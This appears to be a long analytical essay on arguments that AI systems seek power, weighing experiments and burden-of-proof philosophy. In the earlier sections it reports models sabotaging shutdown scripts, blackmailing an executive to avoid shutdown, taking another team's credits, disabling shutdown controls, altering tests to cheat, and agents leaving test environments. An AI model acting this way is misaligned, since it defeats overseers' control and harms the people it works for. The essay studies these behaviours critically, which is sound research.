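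Newer models keep to the goals users assign them much better than older models did. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that every agent they tested tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks and under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in a similar stock-trading simulation, where the agent must maximise profit while messages urge it to cut emissions instead. The newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

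An agent that keeps an assigned goal until the job is done can have a reason to avoid shutdown before then, so this kind of stability is enough for the fork. An agent would probably need a goal that outlasts the job to permanently disempower people.

Training might produce such a goal by accident, for instance if a habit of cheating grew into broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks about 80% of the time, partly by altering the tests. Models trained this way scored 0% on the main measure of broader misalignment, although in GPT-4o an internal feature linked to a toxic persona became more active. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that broader misalignment did emerge from cheating in its own experiments, so the outcome seems to depend on how the models are trained.

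### Long-range planning

A system that pursues the wrong goal over a long period has to make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes have this consistency. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, and partly variance if its answers change between attempts. Hägele and colleagues put most questions to each model at least 30 times and calculated the share of the error that came from variance. This share rose as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

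Models can get better at long tasks even as variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a model's total error falls from 50 to 10 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%. The part due to bias still falls, from 25 to 2. Models have improved quickly at long tasks. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The results of Hägele and colleagues, from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are thus some evidence that models don't consistently pursue a wrong goal, but not evidence that they can't plan.

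### A preference for keeping options

If keeping options open helps with most goals, training a model to get results might strengthen its preference for keeping them open. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 test items at 16 stages of its later training. The items covered subjects such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

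The judge found such reasoning in 19 of the 76 answers before reinforcement learning began. The number peaked at 35 early in that stage and fell to 9 by the end of training. So more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase the behaviour.

The test covers only what the model wrote, not what it did. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. The rewards came from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and coding problems, and training on long, open-ended tasks could have a different effect.

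### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly using the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to fetch problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, a message warned that fetching another would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it then immediately fetched the next problem.

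| What the model was told | Runs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 1,000 | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 1,000 | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 1,000 | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 1,000 | 100% |

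Gemini complied in 7% of runs, and the other 93% include any in which it tried to save its work or submit early, as well as any in which it sabotaged the shutdown. Some failures in the second row were more serious, because Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run despite an instruction to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

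Google DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Palisade's follow-up had found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When the team tested Palisade's wording, it also reduced resistance less than the team's own wording did, which suggests that small differences in wording matter a lot.

A reader objected that this is still the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The model works out that it can't finish its task if it is switched off, and a clear instruction merely outweighs that consideration. Developers would then need a separate instruction for every other harmful thing that might help with a task. An investigator replied that the results fit narrow instrumental reasoning about finishing this particular task, and provide no further evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.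 The reader answered that a convergent goal is simply a goal that such reasoning leads to in many different tasks.

The reader seems right about the form of the reasoning, since the agent at the fork has no general wish to survive either. But the distinction matters for predicting what a model will do. A model that stays on only to finish a task should accept shutdown once the task is done, and Gemini did so every time. A model that also had a strong general preference for keeping its options open would still have a reason to stay on.

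### Shortcuts at work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make the situations more ordinary. They gave ten models seven computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. Each model did each job three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They counted shortcuts mainly by automatically checking what had changed on the computer, so the count did not depend on how the models described their own behaviour.

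The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Some of the shortcuts have little to do with survival or resources, so the 5.1% figure does not measure how often the models sought power.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative:

- When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs.
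- When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that the job was critical, by contrast, made no difference to the rate.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the job and in 1 of 210 if it didn't.

The last comparison is good evidence that the models took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful. A model that wanted resources or control for their own sake might have taken them even when doing so wasn't useful. In most of the cases, the model had tried the official procedure first. When one job was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

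### The opportunity to gain power

The theorems take an agent's abilities as given, much as the experiments' designers put a budget or a shutdown script within the agent's reach. A better-protected budget might have produced no cases. But agents can also reach things that nobody meant to give them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments.

An AI system that leaves a test environment still has far less than the near-absolute power that makes Tarsney's prediction strongest. Researchers have also done little testing of slower routes to power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers two studies of self-preservation, and neither tested whether AI systems gather resources or hide their abilities long before any threat of shutdown.

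### What an observed case adds to a theorem

In 2019 Yann LeCun said that fears about machines avoiding shutdown to protect their goals "would only be relevant in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) contrasts this remark with later laboratory findings. The findings refute it more directly than a theorem could. Gemini tried to disable a shutdown script, which showed that a real machine can do this under conditions that other researchers can recreate.

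An observed case doesn't show that the theorem's mechanism caused the behaviour. A model may resist shutdown because staying on serves its goal, because its instructions conflict, or because it is imitating a story about a rebellious machine, and an observer can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models. In its best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model threatens to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown. This shows that a model can choose blackmail without being told to, but in this scenario the model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the overall evidence for self-preservation as weakly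 positive, because the studies can't distinguish self-preservation from simpler reactions to how the scenarios were set up.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats such tests as early warnings. It adds that no study has shown that a deployed model has lasting goals incompatible with human control.

### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and over.

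Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. They criticize its anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and use of words like "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. GPT-4 had a researcher's help in one widely repeated story, in which it hired an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and lied to the worker about being blind. The researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing the menacing details of shutdown tests with something harmless. For example, a model instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

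These criticisms are strongest against claims about how AI systems tend to behave. If a developer says that its model always follows the rules, a single failure disproves the claim, even if the situation was contrived and there was no control condition. But anyone who uses the same failure to argue that models are prone to such behaviour needs controls. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that their analogy fails in one respect, because AI abilities are growing quickly.

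An AI model has been compared to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a model's deepest motives from how it behaves in one situation. But it offers limited reassurance about safety, because a model playing a gangster may have access to tools that can do real harm.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to match their claims to their evidence. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, about whether this causes harm in realistic use, and about why the model does it. They also show that some measurements are fragile. When they rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. After they trained a small model on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.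 Finding a similar rate after training a model on harmful material therefore shows very little about the effect of that material.

One could reply that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. They object only to overstating what it establishes.

Newer experiments address some of these complaints. The Gemini and shortcut experiments both had control conditions, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests into recordings of other tasks, so researchers don't have to invent a dramatic scenario for each request.

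### No failures in 10,000 runs

One failure refutes the claim that a model never resists shutdown, as long as the claim covers the test conditions, but no number of successful runs can prove it. Suppose a model complies in all of 10,000 independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So at 95% confidence, the model could still fail in up to about 3 runs out of 10,000. In a million similar situations a day, that would be up to about 300 failures.

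When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the highest failure rate compatible with the result. That rate is 0.3% for Gemini, which had no failures in 1,000 runs, and about 1.8% for GPT-5.5, which took no shortcuts in 168 runs. Even the GPT-5.5 figure is shaky, because those runs consisted of 56 situations with only three attempts at each.

The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Gemini's written reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Gemini complied in every run when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, but failed to comply in 16% of runs when they said only that it must comply. Another 9,000 perfect runs with the clearer wording would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 3 in 10,000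 for that wording, but the rate with the other wording would still be about 16%.

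## Does showing a possibility shift the burden of proof?

Someone can accept that an AI catastrophe is possible and still think it very unlikely. According to the last step in the defence of the power-seeking models, this person must prove that AI is safe. Whether this requirement is fair depends on what a burden of proof is and what can shift it. A small chance of enormous harm may justify precautions whoever bears the burden, but the issue here is what to believe rather than what to do.

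### Who owes reasons to whom

The evidential burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim, and it can be heavier for one side than for the other. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) say in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that the side with the heavier burden must provide better evidence or arguments. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and if it fails, the defendant goes free even if the defence said nothing.

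Dare and Kingsbury argue that, in general, everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it. They see debates in which one side wins by default as exceptions, although people often assume that every debate works this way. A court needs a default because it has to reach a verdict, and the default favours the defendant because the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. People who only want to find out what is true have no such reason to favour one answer.

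Philosophers also disagree about whether a speaker must defend a claim whenever someone questions it. Egalitarians say the speaker must support the claim or withdraw it. Foundationalists say some claims, perhaps including "I had breakfast this morning", need no support until someone gives a reason to think they are false. Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, defends a broadly egalitarian position. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, rejects the existing arguments for both positions and asks instead which rule works better in practice.

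The two rules give much the same result for AI. "AI will never endanger humanity" and "AI will wipe us out" are both contested forecasts, not everyday reports that we accept on someone's word. Anyone who asserts either one has to give reasons, and had to before anyone built a model. Someone who says only "I don't see why I should believe that" has asserted neither forecast, so they don't have to give reasons.

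Douglas Walton, who studied argumentation, placed presumption between asserting something and merely supposing it. A speaker who asserts a claim has to back it up, whereas a speaker who offers a presumption asks the other side to accept it for now or rebut it. For example, a court may presume that someone missing for seven years is dead, and a relative who disagrees has to produce evidence that the person is alive. This presumption is based on what usually happens to people missing that long and on the practical need to settle their affairs. A model in which an agent avoids shutdown doesn't show what usually happens, so it gives little support to a presumption that real AI systems are dangerous.

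The usual rules for placing the burden of proof don't settle much. *Burden of proof a negociable argumentative chore*, a 1998 conference paper, describes a rule that anyone who makes an unlikely claim must prove it. Presumption favours what already exists, so only change needs a justification. Both sides of the AI debate can use this rule. One side can point out that humanity has survived every technology so far, and the other that machines more capable than people would be an enormous change. Another common rule gives the burden to whoever makes the positive claim. But the same forecast can be worded positively, as "AI will destroy humanity", or negatively, as "humanity will not survive AI".

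Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden based on the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it, or the consequences, and concludes that none of them helps in philosophy. Heck (2017), answering a question from the public, suspected that philosophers who argue about the burden are usually arguing about which view was more plausible to begin with or currently has the best arguments. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it!*, found that people in disputes about pseudoscience often misapply the burden of proof or use it merely as a rhetorical tactic.

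The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat arguments as evidence that should raise or lower a person's confidence by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. To reach even odds, they would need evidence that is 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% needs no evidence to reach even odds. So a heavier burden of proof can simply mean a lower starting probability. In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford point out that a court needs a threshold because it has to act, while people in a discussion often only want to change each other's confidence. Such a discussion may have no threshold that anyone has to meet.

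### Not shown safe, not shown dangerous

"Nobody has shown that AI is safe, so it is dangerous" and "Nobody has shown that AI is dangerous, so it is safe" are both arguments from ignorance. Each uses the lack of proof for one answer as proof of the other.

Some arguments from ignorance are good ones, though, and Hahn and Oaksford's approach explains why. Suppose 20% of new drugs of some kind are harmful. A trial detects 90% of the harmful ones and never raises a false alarm. If a drug passes, the chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 2.4%:

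(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If the trial detected only 10% of harmful drugs, the chance that the drug is harmful would fall only to about 18%. Finding no harm is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the search was more likely to detect any harm that existed.

Thousands of trouble-free shutdown tests are weak evidence that no later system will disempower humanity, since Kovarik and colleagues may be right that current methods can't detect that danger. Similarly, the lack of a safety proof is almost no evidence that a large neural network is dangerous. Nobody knows how to prove that such a network will always behave well, so we would lack a proof even if it were harmless.

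### From 1% to 2%

A proof that catastrophe is possible can also raise a person's estimate of the risk, but only if that person had some doubt that it was possible. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is impossible in principle, and a 2% chance that it will happen if it is possible. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 2%, or 1%. A sound proof that catastrophe is possible raises this to 2%. A colleague who agrees with the 2% figure but never doubted that catastrophe was possible has an overall estimate of 2% both before and after the proof.

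The effect is larger for someone who was nearly certain that catastrophe was impossible. A person who thought there was a 1% chance that it was possible would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.02% to 2%, a hundredfold increase. But nobody's estimate would rise above the probability they already gave to catastrophe assuming it is possible.

The example assumes that the proof does not change the 2%. If the proof showed that a common programming mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the engineer should raise the 2% as well. She would then be responding to how easily a catastrophe could happen, and not only to the fact that it is possible. The proof also has to concern the kind of possibility she doubted. If she doubted that anyone could build such a machine, a proof that a set of assumptions about one is consistent should leave her at 1%.

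The proof does change what she has to justify. She can no longer say that it may well be impossible, so she needs a new reason to keep believing that the risk is 1%. But she can believe that the risk is 2% without proving that AI is safe. She needs some reason for saying 2% rather than 20%, just as she and her colleague both needed reasons for their estimates before the proof.

### Four ways to survive

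The clearest attempt to shift the burden relies on much more than bare possibility. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false. Writers on AI risk usually describe how humanity might be destroyed, and sceptics answer that this is speculation. Cappelen and colleagues ask for stories of survival instead, which they write "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics to explain how humanity will survive".

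They look ahead a few thousand years, which makes survival harder. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people could no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world governed by AI systems that leave people a good deal of freedom.

In a "technical plateau", the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems may speed up their own improvement once they are about as capable as people. They add that the threat may not require superhuman intelligence, because millions of human-level systems in control of weapons and large parts of the economy could also come into conflict with people. Some sceptics argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that the supply of human writing will run out. Cappelen and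 colleagues think these objections matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though people disagree about the danger, companies and governments want the benefits, and a country that stops cannot make its rivals stop. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the more plausible ways to get a ban. They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But they also note that cars are still legal despite killing more than a million people a year.

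The third story is "alignment", in which extremely powerful systems exist but have no wish to destroy us. They wouldn't have to be saints. A machine interested only in obscure mathematics would do. Cappelen and colleagues raise four challenges:

- Companies will train AI workers to advance the interests of some people against others, so the workers' goals will conflict with those of many humans.
- AI systems will need scarce resources and may resist human control. Instrumental convergence is part of this challenge.
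- If indifferent machines left for outer space, developers would go back to work and build some that were more useful.
- Current training methods don't inspire confidence.

In the "oversight" story, powerful AI systems want to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years (0.999^3000). Cappelen and colleagues also expect new dangers to sometimes outpace safety technology. As long as AI seems safe, developers will be tempted to make it more powerful.

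To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply together the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. These are their main examples:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
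| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the difference in the chance of *survival*, which is less than threefold (99.99% for the optimist against about 34%).

Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose the two plateaus together give humanity at most an 80% chance of survival. To keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%, alignment and oversight must then save us in at least 75% of the remaining cases. They call this quite a strong attitude. But someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, reaches 75%. Someone who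 gave all four routes a 68% chance would put the risk of destruction at about 1%. A low estimate therefore doesn't require the strong optimist's 90% for each route, and the argument depends on how much the challenges should lower each figure.

### The commentaries

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several commentaries on the article and a reply in 2025. Vredenburgh (2025) describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways we could be saved. Vredenburgh considers the shift in the burden of proof an advantage because people who are confident of survival have to state their assumptions about AI and human institutions.

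But Vredenburgh thinks the model leaves out dangers that build up gradually. A financial crisis, for example, develops as many banks that depend on each other become more fragile over the years, until some shock sets off a collapse. Fairly modest AI systems could weaken economies, armies and governments in a similar way, so a technical plateau might not prevent disaster. Vredenburgh would also include a future in which people survive in misery. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that they left this out, and add that if modest systems could cause extinction over several centuries, this would not count as a technical plateau under their definition. Their definition keeps the model consistent but makes the sceptic's task harder, since showing that AI will remain fairly modest is no longer enough.

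Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, puts the burden of proof back on those who predict disaster. He argues that the four challenges to alignment should not greatly lower anyone's confidence in it, and do not make the strong optimist's 90% unreasonable. He compares AI to nation states, which also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into conflicts. Before concluding that states will destroy humanity, we would want an account of how, including the role of nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them. Svarc finds no comparable account for AI in the article.

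Svarc thinks instrumental convergence doesn't fill this gap because it leaves open how far an agent will go to get power, a point Thorstad also makes. Svarc says the challenge needs a much stronger premise, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. It holds that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity. This premise is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

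Svarc also thinks the evidence against current training methods is weak. Cappelen and colleagues had cited a paper by Rohin Shah and others on systems that learn unintended goals. In one of its examples, a model asks the user an unnecessary question before working out a sum. Shah and colleagues warned that they had designed many of the examples to show the problem, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

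Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant the challenges to show only that alignment's chance of success is below the strong optimist's 90%, not to prove that it will fail. They add that states keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which works only between powers of roughly comparable strength, so people may be unable to deter much more powerful machines. For better evidence, they point to newer experiments in which leading models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have adopted new values.

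Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to Svarc's point about instrumental convergence. They break the danger into three probabilities: that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. If these were 50%, 40% and 20%, for example, the chance of a catastrophe arising this way would be 4%. They say they only need this danger to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points.

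This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A sceptic who thinks alignment has an 85% chance now agrees with them about alignment. If this sceptic gives each of the other three routes a 50% chance, the chance of destruction is about 1.9%. The reply doesn't oblige this sceptic to prove that AI is safe.

### Is destruction the default?

Multiplying the four chances of failure counts every future outside the four stories as one in which humanity is destroyed. Dung (2025) objects that people may have overlooked some way of surviving. For example, many superhuman AI systems might hold one another in check, even if none shared our goals and we could no longer control them. Dung therefore regards the result as an upper bound on the risk. Arguments that start from particular ways of being destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, may leave out some of those ways and so give a lower bound. Dung recommends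 using both methods.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but the friend's actual reason will usually be on it. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people know from experience why their friends miss parties, while nobody has experience of living alongside superhuman AI.

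Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much an incomplete list of routes could affect the risk estimate. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth route, "something nobody has thought of", and gives it a 50% chance, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If that fifth route turns out to be four separate routes with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing a figure.

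Grossi also shows how the estimate could be too low. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and this won't work if the AI isn't aligned. Suppose half of the chance of successful oversight depends on such methods. If alignment fails, the chance that oversight works then falls from 50% to 25%, and the moderate optimist's risk rises to about 9.4%. Dung's upper bound therefore holds only if the figures for the four routes are not too optimistic.

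Dung draws a different lesson about the burden of proof from the one Cappelen and colleagues stated. It is hard to argue for either a high risk or survival. Neither side may assume its view is true until someone refutes it, and both should be confident only when they have strong arguments.

It can still be useful to ask sceptics how they think humanity will survive. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz and colleagues distinguish the support a claim needs before someone should believe it from the duty to offer arguments during a discussion. They argue that giving one side more of this duty often helps people find the truth. For example, a research group might ask its most optimistic member to explain exactly how a project will succeed. This may expose a weak assumption, but a poor talk would not give the group reason to conclude that the project will fail. The request for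 survival stories is a good one if it is treated as a way to divide up the work of arguing, not as a reason to make destruction the default belief.

### Strong claims and strong arguments

Thorstad holds that stronger claims need stronger arguments, and writes that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit "should be given a correspondingly strong argument". He thinks the unprecedented international concern about existential risk from AI also needs correspondingly strong arguments to support it, and that the leading arguments aren't yet strong enough.

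A defender of the models can easily meet this demand by claiming only that catastrophe is possible. But that claim gives the sceptical engineer a reason to move from 1% to 2%, and gives her colleague no reason to move at all. To justify a much larger change, an argument has to support a claim about what is likely, which is the kind of claim Thorstad has in mind.

The demand for evidence seems especially fair when someone predicts disaster with near certainty. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains less evidence than its title would lead readers to expect. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Still, they are right that readers would expect a great deal of evidence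 from a book with that title.

Confident sceptics have to meet the same standard. Someone who puts the chance of destruction over the next few thousand years at 0.01% is also making a very strong claim, so Cappelen and colleagues are right to ask that person for a strong argument, whether or not one accepts their own figure of 5%.

### Models of safe agents

One objection is that possibility results cancel out, because a model of a safe agent is as easy to build as a model of a dangerous one. At the fork, the agent shuts down if shutdown has the highest reward, and in Thorstad's Dreamland, most reward assignments favour a harmless outcome. If a proof that catastrophe is possible obliged sceptics to prove that AI is safe, a proof that safety is possible would oblige their opponents to prove that it is dangerous, and each side could keep shifting the burden back to the other.

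People can answer one story with another in the same way. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares with stories in which superintelligent AI turns out to be aligned. In the first, people create an aligned successor to human researchers, and it solves the remaining problems. The post says the argument for doom isn't completely false but doesn't justify so much confidence.

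Defenders of the models can reply that the two sides make different kinds of claim. "AI is safe" is a claim about every system, whereas one dangerous system is enough to make "AI is dangerous" true. A thousand safe systems don't make up for one that permanently disempowers humanity. If each of a thousand systems independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 37%. A model of one safe agent therefore doesn't show that AI as a whole is safe.

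The reply is right about what would make AI as a whole safe, but it doesn't show that a *possible* dangerous system is enough to refute a claim of safety. It takes an actual black swan, not just a possible one, to refute the claim that all swans are white. Similarly, a possible catastrophe refutes "AI could never cause a catastrophe" but not "AI will not cause a catastrophe". Someone may have good reasons for the weaker claim, such as confidence in the people who train and test these systems.

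Predictions of doom can be just as sweeping. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" covers every superintelligent system that anyone might build. Showing that a safe one is possible would refute the claim that superintelligence could never be safe, but not the claim that the systems people actually build will kill everyone.

Few well-known sceptics say that a catastrophe could never happen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics have mostly made their case in the media rather than in scholarly work. One of the most common arguments it found is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, which could be true even if extinction were possible. It quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".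 Mitchell didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that such a system would necessarily care, but a catastrophe could still be very unlikely even if it wouldn't.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a stronger claim in the title of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Thorstad cites the book among the challenges to the idea that people could build AI powerful enough to disempower humanity. A sound proof that such machines are possible would refute this kind of scepticism, but the power-seeking models can't provide one because they assume the agent's abilities.

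## Do high stakes justify acting on a danger that has not been ruled out?

A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely may still have good reason to guard against it, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Whether a precaution makes sense depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm the precaution might prevent, and what people must give up to take it.

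### How likely is likely enough?

The simplest rule compares the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. If a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would prevent it, the rule says to take the precaution when

p × L > C

In other words, the probability has to be higher than C ÷ L. Suppose delaying a powerful AI system by a year would lead to 80,000 deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, but would prevent any catastrophe that would otherwise kill all 8 billion people. The threshold is then 80,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 100,000. If the delay removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be one in 10,000.

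High stakes lower the probability of harm needed to justify a precaution, but they don't show that the danger is that likely. A proof that catastrophe is possible is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in 10^30, so it can't show that the chance is above a threshold such as one in 100,000. The fact that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe is even weaker support, because it doesn't show that the catastrophe is possible.

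A possibility proof changes the decision only if it moves someone's estimate across the threshold. The engineer whose estimate rose from 1% to 2% because of a proof was already far above the threshold of one in 100,000, so by this rule she should have supported the delay before she saw the proof.

Many people have no estimate to multiply, so they cannot apply the rule. Decision theorists speak of risk when we know the probabilities and of uncertainty when we don't. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) adds "great uncertainty", in which we may not even know what our options are or what could follow from them. The paper is about nanotechnology, whose critics feared that self-replicating machines might one day replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such machines could be built.

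### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle offers guidance without probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of it. The principle has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Conference statement goes further by calling for precautionary measures and placing the burden of proof, here a decision burden, on those who propose an activity.

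The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all these versions. The damage condition sets how bad the possible harm must be. The knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be that the activity could cause that harm. The remedy is the action to take when both conditions are met. One version might require a warning label if a chemical could make people ill and animal studies suggest that it does. Another might ban a technology if it could wipe out humanity and nobody has ruled this out. Anyone who argues from a possibility model to a ban on advanced AI uses a version like the second, with a very weak knowledge condition and a very strong remedy.

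Stephen Gardiner's "core" version is much more selective. It starts from maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin chooses the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, which draw on the work of John Rawls:

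- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

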